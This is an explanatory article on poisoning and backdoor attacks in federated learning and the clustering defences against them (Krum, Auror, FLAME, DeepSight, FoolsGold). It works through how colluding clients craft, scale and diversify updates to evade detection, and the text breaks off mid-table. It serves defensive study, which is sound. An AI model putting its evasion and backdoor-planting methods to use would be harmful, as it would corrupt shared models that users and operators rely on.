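# Clustering defences against colluding clients in federated learning, and how attackers diversify to evade them

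## How can clients poison a shared model, and what does coordination add?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. For example, the best training data for a phone keyboard that predicts the next word is what people actually type, which few of them would want to upload. Instead, each phone computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change, the update, to a central server, which combines the updates it receives. The participants, or clients, can also be hospitals or banks. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's iOS 13 among the early uses, and gives 50 to 5,000 devices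 per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical sizes for a phone application.

The server never sees the training data. This protects the data's owners, but it also means the server can't check a client's update against the data behind it, so a client can send a harmful one. Clustering defences try to catch such clients by sorting updates into groups and discarding or down-weighting the suspicious ones. Attackers who work together try to keep their updates from being grouped together.

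### One round of training

The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written w_t. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on them, and repeats. The client's update Δ_k is its new list of parameters minus the old one. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

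$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here n_k is the number of training examples client k holds and n is the total over the clients in the round. (McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of their updates, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to one.)

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem, though real models have thousands to billions. Suppose four honest clients with equal amounts of data send (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1), (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.2). The average is (1, 0), so the model moves one unit to the right. A fifth client then joins, claims to have as much data as each of the others, and sends (−4, 5). The average of all five is (0, 1), so the model moves one unit up and not at all in the direction the honest clients agreed on.

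The attacker found (−4, 5) by choosing the outcome first and then solving for the update, which is five times the target minus the sum of what everyone else sent. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates using any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can make it output any vector. Real attackers will seldom know the other updates exactly, but they can make a decent guess from how the shared model changes between rounds.

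This attacker can be detected by the size of its update, which is about six times as long as an honest one. An attacker who has to keep every update short will need other clients to collude with.

### What attackers want

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse in general. Most of the theory assumes the extreme version, the Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything. A targeted attacker tries to change the model's behaviour only on particular inputs, so that nobody notices. Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between the two, and note that targeted attacks may need fewer attackers because the change is narrower.

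Label flipping and backdoors are two common targeted attacks. In label flipping, the attacker trains on real examples with wrong labels, such as handwritten 1s marked as 7s, so that the shared model learns to classify 1s as 7s. In a backdoor attack, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a trigger. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) uses both attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its backdoor trigger is one white pixel in the bottom-right corner, and the attackers label every image with that pixel as a 7. A trigger can also be a natural feature of the input. For example, a model can learn to classify all green cars as birds, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the test image.

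Only one variety of backdoor attack leaves the training labels unchanged. The white-pixel attack relabels its images, although *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoor attacks as leaving the labels unchanged.

Both attacks start from corrupted data, but a client can also set the values of its update directly. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, because training on poisoned data produces a poisoned update. A defence that stops arbitrary malicious updates would therefore stop data poisoning too.

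Two numbers measure how an attack went. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, such as the share of 1s it reads as 7s. An untargeted attacker wants main-task accuracy to be low, while a backdoor attacker wants both numbers to be high. A defence also has to be judged on both, because a server that discards every update has an attack success rate near zero but a useless model.

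### Lone attackers, sybils and hijacked clients

A lone attacker controls one client, which may take part in training once or never if the system samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions. A single large update may install a backdoor, but the attacker cannot renew the backdoor or hide the size of the update.

Sybils are several client identities that one adversary controls. An attacker can create them wherever joining is easy and the operator does not verify accounts or devices. Separately compromised clients are real participants, hijacked one by one or run by different people, who coordinate towards a shared goal. The server may not be able to distinguish the two cases using only the updates, but they give attackers different resources. Hijacked clients bring their owners' real data and possibly a record of honest participation, while sybils start with whatever data the adversary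 has.

Fung and colleagues sort sybil strategies along three lines, and the scheme fits hijacked clients nearly as well. One line is where the updates come from:

- Clones train on the same poisoned dataset.
- Act-alikes train on different datasets.
- Clowns skip training and send synthetic gradients, vectors that an algorithm has made up to do the job.

Clones do not send identical updates, incidentally, if each one draws its own random batches. Their updates scatter around a common direction.

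Sybils also differ in how closely they coordinate. Uncoordinated sybils all push the model in the same direction to try to outweigh the honest clients. Swarms exchange information occasionally. Puppets synchronise in every round, so the adversary can compute all their updates jointly, which makes the more elaborate attacks possible. Finally, sybils differ in churn. Remainers stay in the system for long periods and can build up a reputation, while churners leave and rejoin under new identities so that the server cannot link their activity. When Fung and colleagues surveyed the field, most attacks used uncoordinated sybils, and the synchronised attacks they found were all untargeted.

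Adding identities gives an attacker more influence but, in the threat model of Fung and colleagues, no more information, because every sybil receives the same copy of the shared model and none sees an honest client's update. Blanchard and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who knows all the other updates and the server's aggregation rule. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which attacker each paper assumes.

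Coordination also solves the problem that any one client rarely participates. If an adversary controls enough clients, some of them are likely to be in nearly every round, and those in an early round can set up the attack for those in a later one. Fung and colleagues used this persistence to attack the training schedule. Many systems stop training once the error stops improving, and five sybils among ten honest clients could keep training running for as long as they chose.

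### Length, distance and direction

An update is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Its length, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is about 1.02 for the first honest client above and 6.4 for the attacker. The Euclidean distance between two updates is the length of their difference. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

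$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular updates and −1 for opposite ones. The updates from the first and fourth honest clients, (1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.2), have a similarity of 0.92. The updates from the first honest client and the attacker have a similarity of −0.46.

If the attacker shrinks its update to a tenth of its size, (−0.4, 0.5), its distance from the first honest client's update falls from 6.9 to 1.4, but the cosine similarity stays at −0.46. Fung and colleagues prefer cosine similarity because attackers can freely change an update's length, while its direction reflects the update's objective.

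Norm clipping is the simplest answer to oversized updates. The server sets a limit M and scales anything longer down to M, leaving the direction alone. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the formula, in which the server replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

With M = 1.2 in the example, the honest updates are unchanged and the attacker's becomes (−0.75, 0.94). The average is then about (0.65, 0.19), still mostly to the right. But if four colluding clients each send (−1, 0.66), just inside the limit, the average of the eight updates is (0, 0.33), and the model moves straight up again, only more slowly. The attack is therefore still possible with clipping, but the attacker needs more clients.

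In experiments, clipping weakened backdoors but did not always stop them. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), limiting the size of each client's update to 10 cut backdoor success on the image dataset CIFAR10 from 90% to 26% without hurting the main task. On Reddit comments, the same limit left success between 60% and 70% for three backdoors. Adding a little random noise after clipping lowered success on Sentiment140, a set of tweets, from about 43% to about 35%. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested clipping with noise against larger groups and found the backdoor still effective when the attacker held at least 5% of participants in a single round (50 out of 1,000). Limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly lowered main-task accuracy.

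### Averages that resist outliers

Another option is to replace the average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements that work on one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. For the five updates above, including (−4, 5), it gives (1.0, 0.1). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest fraction β of each parameter's values, then averages the rest. With β = 20%, it drops one value at each end and gives about (0.97, 0.07).

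Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. The attacker scores about 98, and no honest client scores above 0.12. The second and third clients tie for the lowest score at 0.10, so Krum selects the lower-numbered one. Multi-Krum uses the same scores, but removes the f highest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

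Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. A simpler rule would select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and Blanchard and colleagues show how two attackers can beat it. In the earlier example with four honest clients, one attacker sends (−14, 20), which pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends (−2, 4), the average of all six updates. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server selects (−2, 4). The first attacker gives up its own chance of selection to make its partner's update central. A single client could not do this, and it is an early example of malicious updates that differ from each other on purpose. The attack fails under Krum because the distant update is not among any other update's nearest neighbours.

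These rules come with proofs, and the proofs come with conditions. Krum's guarantee needs n greater than 2f + 2, honest updates drawn independently from one distribution, and random variation among them that is small compared with the true gradient. Multi-Krum had no such proof for years, although practitioners preferred it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the first one, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's. Yin and colleagues established a limit that applies to every method. With m machines holding n examples each, a fraction α of them malicious, no algorithm can push the error below the order of

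$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

even on well-behaved (strongly convex) problems. The second term shrinks as more machines join. The first does not, so attackers who keep their share of the total keep their influence too, however good the defence.

Federated learning breaks the condition that all clients' data come from one distribution. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if they are divided as though all the examples had been shuffled and dealt out at random. But each phone holds its own user's words and photos, so the data are non-IID and honest updates differ from one another, which makes it harder to defend a model by comparing updates.

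In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, ten honest clients each held a single digit from MNIST, and between zero and nine sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. Under plain averaging, the attack success rate rose sharply once the sybils outnumbered the one honest client holding 1s. Multi-Krum did especially poorly, even though the experimenters set it to use the true number of sybils. It removed honest clients as outliers because they were scattered while the sybils were bunched together. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew. The exact thresholds deserve limited weight, because the model was very simple and one client per digit is about as non-IID as data can get. The mechanism is still a concern, because a rule that favours updates close to each other will also favour a tight group of attackers.

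### What the server can see

In the basic protocol, the server receives each update separately, so it can compute lengths, distances and cosines. Each client also reports how much data it has, but the server cannot verify that number, inspect the data or observe the training. Whether the server can track a client over time depends on the system. Hospitals that train a model together are identifiable and take part in most rounds, but Avent and colleagues describe phone deployments in which the server cannot address clients individually and most appear only once.

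Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides even the separate updates from the server, which learns only their sum. Operators have good reason to want it, because an update can leak a client's data. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a simple text model takes word counts as input, and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

Ordinary clustering cannot work when the server sees only the sum of the updates, because it has no individual updates to compare or group. In the first example, the server would see only (0, 5). Five honest clients each sending (0, 1) would produce the same sum, as would many other combinations.

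Some defences still partly work under secure aggregation. Clients can attach a cryptographic proof that their update is within the length limit, so norm clipping remains possible, though Avent and colleagues noted in 2019 that making such proofs efficient was still a research problem. Researchers have also used a few secure sums to approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Grouping clients by the direction of their updates requires more than a few secure sums. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold, their similarity-based defence, assumes secure aggregation is off, and an operator who wants to cluster updates in the ordinary way must also give up that protection.

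## How do defenders use clusters of updates to single out attackers?

Without secure aggregation, the server can inspect each client's update and must decide which ones to trust. Clustering defences can differ widely in what they compare, how they measure distance, which clustering algorithm they use, and how they decide which cluster is malicious.

An update can have millions of entries, and a backdoor may noticeably change only a few of them, so some defences compare only the last layer of the network, or selected parameters, instead of whole updates. RFLBAT, a defence that *Venomancer* (2024) describes, first compresses the updates with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which they vary most.

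Defences usually measure the distance between updates as either Euclidean distance or cosine distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). *MUDGUARD* (2022) combines the two approaches. It computes an adjusted cosine similarity, which is sensitive to length as well as direction, for every pair of clients, then clusters the clients by the Euclidean distance between their lists of similarities.

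Some clustering algorithms, such as k-means, need to know in advance how many clusters to look for. Others, such as HDBSCAN, work out the number from how densely the points are packed. Neither kind can tell which cluster is malicious, so the defence also needs a decision rule. Most designers assume that honest clients outnumber attackers, and trust the largest cluster. (FoolsGold does the reverse and penalises clients for being too similar.)

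### K-means with two clusters

In two-cluster k-means, the server picks two starting centres and assigns each update to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of the updates assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no update changes cluster.

Take the four honest clients from the earlier example, who send (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1), (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.2). Add two colluding clients who send (−1.0, 0.6) and (−0.9, 0.5). These are about as long as the honest updates, so clipping would hardly touch them. Suppose the server starts, rather unluckily, with the first two honest updates as its centres:

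1. The first and third honest clients form one cluster. The other four clients, attackers included, form the other.
2. The centres move to (1.05, 0.15) and (0, 0.2).
3. The second and fourth honest clients are now closer to (1.05, 0.15), so they switch.
4. The centres move to (1, 0) and (−0.95, 0.55), and no client switches again.

The server treats the smaller cluster as malicious and discards it. The remaining updates average to (1, 0), the honest clients' intended update.

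If the attackers are replaced by a fifth honest client with the update (1.1, 0.2), k-means still produces two clusters, because the server sets the number of clusters to two. From the same starting point, the second and fourth clients end up in the smaller cluster, and the server rejects them. Any defence that always splits the clients in two and rejects the smaller part discards someone in every round, even when nobody is malicious. Honest clients with unusual data are the most likely to be rejected, and the model then learns less from that data.

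One fix is for the server to check how far apart the clusters are before discarding any updates. The two centres are 2.03 apart in the attacked round and 0.34 apart in the honest one, so with any threshold between those values, the server would discard a cluster only in the attacked round. In practice, a defender would not know in advance where to set the threshold.

### Auror: many small votes

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, built this check into an early clustering defence. Auror runs k-means on one parameter at a time instead of on the whole update. In the main experiment, 30 users trained a model on MNIST, each sending gradients with random noise added for privacy. Using the gradients from the first ten epochs, the server proceeds as follows:

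1. For each parameter, it splits the users into two clusters by their gradient values. It keeps the parameter only if the two centres lie more than a limit α apart.
2. For each parameter it has kept, it marks the users in the cluster with fewer than half of all users as suspicious.
3. It removes every user who is suspicious on more than half of the kept parameters, then retrains the model without them.

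Voting over many parameters keeps honest users from being flagged because of an unusual update to just one. When 30% of the users were malicious and taught the model to read 7s as 8s, Auror kept 64 parameters, all in the last layer. Two honest users landed in suspicious clusters three times each, far short of the 32 times that would have put them at risk of being flagged.

Auror assumes that attackers are a minority, that honest users' gradients resemble each other on the parameters that matter, and that attackers' gradients form a separate cluster. If no parameter passes the check against the limit α, Auror treats no user as suspicious and discards no one. But the right α depends on the data. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for a set of German traffic signs, and a server that cannot see the data has no obvious way to choose it.

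In Shen and colleagues' tests without a defence, the attack succeeded on average 65% of the time with 10% malicious users and 96% with 30%. Auror detected every malicious user, whether they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of users. It brought attack success below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. These attackers were easy to spot, though, because each had filled its entire training set with mislabelled copies of a single digit. When 20% of users were malicious and each poisoned only 14% of its data, Auror detected none of them, and the model read 34% of 5s as 3s. Shen and colleagues count this as a failure for the attacker because evading detection made the attack much less successful, but I doubt the operator of a system that misreads a third of its 5s would agree.

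In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) later reimplemented Auror and tested it against constrain-and-scale, a backdoor attack in which the malicious client trains with a penalty for producing an unusual-looking update and then scales up that update. Auror removed no poisoned updates on any of three datasets, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time.

### Splitting clients by angle

Whole updates can also be split by direction, and there is a neat argument for why this should work. It comes from Sattler and Samek (2021), who wanted to group clients whose data suit the same model. Suppose the clients' data come from two distributions, with training errors R₁ and R₂ that no single model can minimise together. Ordinary federated training settles where the weighted average of the gradients is zero:

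$$a_1 \nabla R_1 + a_2 \nabla R_2 = 0$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of the two distributions in the average. Neither gradient is zero at this point, because changing the model could still reduce each group's loss. The weighted gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions. Gradients from two clients with different distributions therefore have a cosine similarity near −1, while those from two clients with the same distribution have one near 1, so the server can separate the groups without seeing any data.

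To filter out attackers with this split, the server would treat them as a group with a different training goal and keep the larger group. The argument then holds only if the honest clients share one goal and the attackers share another.

Clustering by gradient direction also requires that the groups still conflict once training has settled. *Clustered Federated Learning* notes that if one model suits every client, all the gradients shrink towards zero, and the direction of a tiny gradient is mostly noise. *MUDGUARD* similarly objects to plain cosine similarity because even honest clients send updates in different directions near convergence.

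How closely honest updates cluster also depends on how much each client trains before sending one. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) measured the cosine similarities between honest updates without an attack. When clients trained for a while on IID data before sending an update, the updates pointed in almost the same direction. When each client sent a single gradient, similarities varied widely and many were negative, even with IID data, so a defence that looks for a cluster of honest clients may not find one.

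Grouping clients to get better models remains a separate line of work from grouping them to catch attackers. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) described the robustness of recent grouping schemes as largely unexplored.

### Density-based clustering with HDBSCAN

A density-based algorithm groups closely packed points into clusters and labels the rest as noise. The older DBSCAN needs a fixed maximum distance between neighbours. HDBSCAN works out a distance for each cluster from the data, so the server sets a minimum cluster size but not the distance or the number of clusters.

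HDBSCAN first links all the updates into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every update. It then joins updates in order, from the shortest link to the longest. Each group that reaches the minimum size becomes a candidate cluster, and the algorithm keeps the most stable candidates, roughly those that stay together over a wide range of distances.

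With cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of four, HDBSCAN separates the two attackers from the four honest clients in the k-means example. The attackers join first, at a distance of 0.0006, but a pair is too small to count as a cluster. The second and fourth honest clients join at 0.004, the first and third at 0.006, and these two pairs merge at 0.02 to form a candidate cluster of four. The attackers connect to it only at 1.74. All six clients together are also a candidate, but a far less evenly packed one, so HDBSCAN keeps the four honest clients and labels the attackers as noise.

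### FLAME: filter, clip and add noise

FLAME applies HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1, which is 51 for 100 clients. Two clusters of that size cannot exist, so the server gets a single majority cluster and rejects every update outside it. Nguyen and colleagues preferred this to a fixed number of clusters because an attacker who plants as many different backdoors as there are clusters can get at least one backdoored update grouped with honest ones.

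They did not expect the filter to catch every poisoned update. An attacker can always make an update look more normal, at the price of a weaker backdoor. So FLAME filters out the updates with large differences in direction, and uses clipping and noise to deal with whatever gets through. In each round, the server:

1. computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients;
2. runs HDBSCAN and keeps the L clients in the majority cluster;
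3. measures the length of every client's update, rejected ones included, and takes the median S_t;
4. clips the kept updates to length S_t and averages them with equal weights, since clients can lie about how much data they have;
5. adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to S_t.

In symbols, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\|\Delta_l\|}\right)\Delta_l + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S_t$$

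The median makes the clipping limit hard to manipulate. In the six-client example, it rises only from 1.02 to 1.06 if both attackers make their updates ten times longer. As long as honest clients are a majority, the median cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update. Unlike a fixed limit, it also adapts as honest updates get shorter during training. On network traffic from household devices, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but drove main-task accuracy to zero, while a limit of 10 let the backdoor through once at least 35% of the attackers' data was poisoned.

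Nguyen and colleagues describe FLAME's filter as comparing updates, and say that scaling an update does not affect its cosine distances. But their algorithm measures the distances between the clients' complete models, and scaling an update does change those. Suppose the current model is (10, 0), an honest client sends the update (1.0, 0.2) and an attacker sends (−0.4, 0.5). The updates have a cosine similarity of −0.46, while the resulting models, (11, 0.2) and (9.6, 0.5), have a similarity of 0.999. If the attacker scales its update by ten, the similarity between the updates does not change, but the similarity between the models falls to 0.78. Anyone reimplementing FLAME has to choose whether to compare updates or models.

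The noise comes with a theorem, based on differential privacy. This is a guarantee that changing some of the training data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. If poisoned data can hardly change the model, the reasoning goes, no backdoor can survive. The noise factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

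The case for FLAME rests on its experiments, because the theorem guarantees little in practice. Nguyen and colleagues prove the link between unusual updates and the noise needed for linear models only, and they set ε to 3,705 for images, 4,191 for text and 395 for network traffic. Even the smallest value gives a bound of e^395, which rules out practically nothing.

Those experiments show that filtering, clipping and noise work better together. With 40 attackers among 100 clients on the device traffic, removing the backdoor with noise alone required σ = 0.10, which cut main-task accuracy to 54%. After filtering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%.

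FLAME cut the success rate of the constrain-and-scale backdoor attack from 100% to 0% on Reddit comments and device traffic, and from 82% to 0% on CIFAR10. Main-task accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its level without any attack. Three other backdoor attacks on CIFAR10 succeeded at most 4% of the time, although against one of them main-task accuracy was 5 points lower with FLAME than without it.

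FLAME's filter is less impressive when assessed separately. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate", which usually means the share of poisoned updates that a defence catches, but they define it as the share of rejected updates that were poisoned. It was 22% on Reddit, 24% on CIFAR10 and 60% on device traffic, so more than three-quarters of the updates that FLAME rejected on Reddit and CIFAR10 came from honest clients. Unlike two-cluster k-means, HDBSCAN can keep every update, but a filter that only has to keep a bare majority can still reject many honest updates.

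In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, to fill the gap between poisoned and honest updates. FLAME's filter caught none of them. Only a third of the updates it accepted were honest, and with filtering alone the backdoor worked every time. The full system still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the noise it adds, which could remove the backdoor because updates this close to the honest ones carried a weaker version of it. So a low attack success rate for FLAME does not show that its clustering found the attackers.

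A private version of FLAME restores some of the privacy lost through clustering. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers that must not collude. The servers jointly compute the distances, clusters and average without either seeing an update. They use DBSCAN, which is simpler than HDBSCAN. One round took about six hours with 100 clients and the largest model.

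### DeepSight: what has the client been learning?

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) estimates what each client trained on to help distinguish poisoned updates from honest ones based on unusual data.

Their main clue is the network's last layer, which has one output neuron per possible answer. Training on many examples of one label changes that label's neuron a lot. For each output neuron i, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes in its parameters to get an energy E_i, then computes its share of the squared total:

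$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

These shares, which Rieger and colleagues call normalised update energies, roughly indicate the labels in the client's data. Scaling an update does not change them, because the scaling factor cancels out.

DeepSight then counts how many of a client's shares exceed a threshold. The threshold is the client's largest share divided by the number of possible answers, or by 100 if there are more than 100. If an honest client has equal numbers of all ten digits and equal energies for all ten neurons, every share is 0.1, the threshold is 0.01, and the count is 10. An attacker who trains mostly on images labelled 7 might have an energy of 5 for the neuron for 7 and 1 for each of the others. Its largest share is then 0.74, the rest are 0.03, the threshold is 0.074, and the count is 1. DeepSight flags any client whose count is at most half the median, so if most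 clients have a count of 10, it flags the attacker.

The defence assumes that an effective backdoor needs narrow training data. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who trains heavily on the backdoor ends up with narrow data, which the count reveals. An attacker who mixes in plenty of ordinary data gets a weak backdoor and can only compensate by scaling up the update, which clipping prevents. The defence also assumes that honest clients have more varied data, but an honest client with images of only one digit would also score 1.

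DeepSight uses clustering as a second check on the flags. It runs HDBSCAN on three descriptions of each client and combines the groupings. The first description is the list of energy shares. The second is the cosine distance between updates, using only the bias terms of the last layer. The third compares the client's model with the shared model. The server feeds 20,000 random inputs to both and, for each possible label, averages the ratio of their predicted probabilities. Clients with similar data should raise and lower the probabilities of the same labels. Because the server is only measuring a general tilt towards some labels, it can use random noise and needs no data of its own.

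The server then rejects every cluster in which the share of flagged clients reaches a limit, which *Venomancer* set to one third in a later test. An honest client flagged by mistake is kept if enough of its cluster is unflagged, while an attacker that escapes flagging is rejected if its cluster reaches the limit. Cluster size doesn't affect the decision, so a small group of honest clients with unusual data can stay. The server clips and averages the remaining updates. Rieger and colleagues reported that DeepSight mitigated the leading backdoor attacks of the time with a negligible effect on main-task accuracy.

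| | Auror, Shen and colleagues | Angle-based split, Sattler and Samek | FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues | DeepSight, Rieger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Single parameters | Whole updates | Whole updates or models | Last layer and outputs |
| Distance | Difference in gradient value | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine, plus differences in energy shares and outputs |
| Clustering | K-means, two clusters | Split by direction | HDBSCAN, minimum n/2 + 1 | HDBSCAN, three descriptions combined |
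| What it rejects | Users often in the smaller cluster | The smaller group, if used as a filter | Everyone outside the majority cluster | Clusters with many flagged clients |
| Honest clients | Majority, with similar gradients | Agree on one goal | Majority, close in direction | Majority, with varied data |
| Attackers | Fall together, away from honest users | Share a conflicting goal | Strong backdoors stand out in direction | Strong backdoors need narrow data |
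| Reported result | All attackers found at 10–30% malicious; success below 5% | Opposite directions reveal conflicting data | Constrain-and-scale cut to 0% on three datasets | Leading backdoors mitigated, negligible accuracy cost |

### When attackers are the majority

If three more colluding clients with updates near (−0.95, 0.55) join the six-client example, five attackers outnumber four honest clients. K-means still separates the two groups correctly, but the server now discards the honest group because it is smaller, and updates the model using only the attackers' updates. Counting clients can't prevent this, because the rule uses only a group's size to decide whether it is honest or malicious.

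FLAME has the same limit. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME worked below 50% and failed above it. Clipping and noise don't help above 50%, because a majority of attackers can also control the median update length, which determines both the clipping limit and the amount of noise.

DeepSight ignores cluster size but also relies on a median. If most clients are attackers who score 1 on the threshold count, the median is 1 and DeepSight flags only clients who score 0.5 or less. No client scores that low, so DeepSight accepts every cluster, keeping both the honest clients and the attackers.

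These defences need an honest majority in each round, and the server often picks only some of the clients. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 10 clients at random, attackers will be a strict majority in about one round in six. With 100 clients per round, the chance falls to about 2%. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with changing groups of clients, but they drew 60 to 90 clients from a population with only 25 attackers, so the attackers could never be a majority. An attacker who can easily create sybils may be able to get a majority without relying on chance.

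Picek, Laoutaris and Liang name two defences, FLTrust and Zeno++, that don't require an honest majority. In both, the server uses its own dataset to judge updates. An operator with such data can use it to decide which cluster to trust, but in many federated systems the server has none.

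## Can updates that are too similar reveal a coordinated group?

FoolsGold treats too much similarity between clients' updates as a sign of collusion, whereas defences like FLAME trust clients whose updates agree. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for attackers who can create as many sybils as they like. It requires neither an honest majority nor a dataset on the server.

The reasoning is that honest clients have different data, so they pull the model in different directions. Sybils in a targeted attack share one hidden goal, such as getting the model to read 1s as 7s, and must keep pushing towards it. Over time, their updates should therefore resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Adding more sybils doesn't help the attacker hide this, because their updates will also resemble the others'.

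FoolsGold compares clients in pairs instead of forming explicit clusters. It gives each client a weight between 0 and 1, which Fung and colleagues call the client's learning rate. The server multiplies the client's update by this weight, so a weight of 0 removes the client from the round.

FoolsGold requires at least one honest client. Every class the model has to recognise must also appear in some honest client's data, because otherwise no client trains the model to label that class correctly. The server must also see individual updates and recognise returning clients, so sybils that keep changing identity would escape the record it builds up.

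### How FoolsGold sets the weights

In each round, the server:

1. adds each client's new update to a running total of its past updates, H_i;
2. computes the cosine similarity cs_ij between every pair of totals, giving more weight to important parameters;
3. notes each client's highest similarity to any other client, v_i;
4. "pardons" clients that look less suspicious than the client they resemble: if v_j is greater than v_i, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by v_i/v_j;
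5. subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get α_i, then divides every α by the largest one;
6. converts each α into a final weight with the formula below, setting anything under 0 to 0 and anything over 1 to 1;
7. multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

$$\text{weight}_i = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

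The number of examples a client claims to hold plays no part in this, so sybils gain nothing by exaggerating it.

The running total in step 1 deals with the randomness of training. If clients computed gradients on all their data, two sybils with the same data would send the same update, and the server could simply look for duplicates. With small random batches, even clones can send quite different updates in any one round. Suppose each sybil's update is a shared malicious part plus random noise r times as long, and the noise is independent across sybils and rounds. In a model with many parameters, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so after T rounds the similarity between two totals is about

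$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2/T}$$

If the noise in each update is three times as long as the part two clients share, the similarity between their accumulated updates is 0.1 after one round and 0.92 after 100, because the shared part adds up while the noise largely cancels. But the similarity between honest clients with similar data rises for the same reason.

Step 2 weights the parameters because some matter to neither the model nor the attack, such as those for MNIST pixels that are always black. Sybils could make their updates look different by changing only those parameters, without weakening the attack. FoolsGold therefore gives more weight to parameters with large values in the model's output layer, or ignores the rest. For deep networks it compares only the output layer, because Fung and colleagues had no simple way to tell which earlier parameters mattered.

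Step 3 uses the highest similarity instead of the average, so one close match is enough to expose a client. But an honest client can also resemble a sybil, especially if it holds the data the attack targets. Pardoning reduces the penalty for that client, because the sybil will usually have an even closer match elsewhere. The division in step 5 then ensures that at least one client always keeps full weight.

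The last formula, a logit function, pushes intermediate values towards 0 or 1. Without it, sybils that are very similar but not identical would keep a small weight. If 990 sybils each had a weight of 0.05, together they would count as much as 49.5 clients with full weight. With κ = 1, the value in Fung and colleagues' experiments, any α below 0.38 becomes 0 and any α above 0.62 becomes 1.

These limits also appear in their proof that training converges. If sybils' similarities stay above 0.62 and honest clients' below 0.38, the server ends up training on the honest updates alone. That honest clients stay below 0.38 is an assumption of the proof, however, and it depends entirely on their data. (The proof also has both limits moving with κ, but in the formula as printed the weight reaches 0 at α = 0.38 whatever κ is.)

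### Two sybils and two honest clients

Suppose a model has three equally important parameters and is in its first round, so each client's total is just its update. Honest client A sends (5, 0, 0) and honest client B sends (0, 5, 0). The two sybils send (0, 3, 4) and (0, 2.9, 4.1). Client B's update partly overlaps with the sybils' updates, perhaps because its data includes the digit they are attacking.

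| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | α | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
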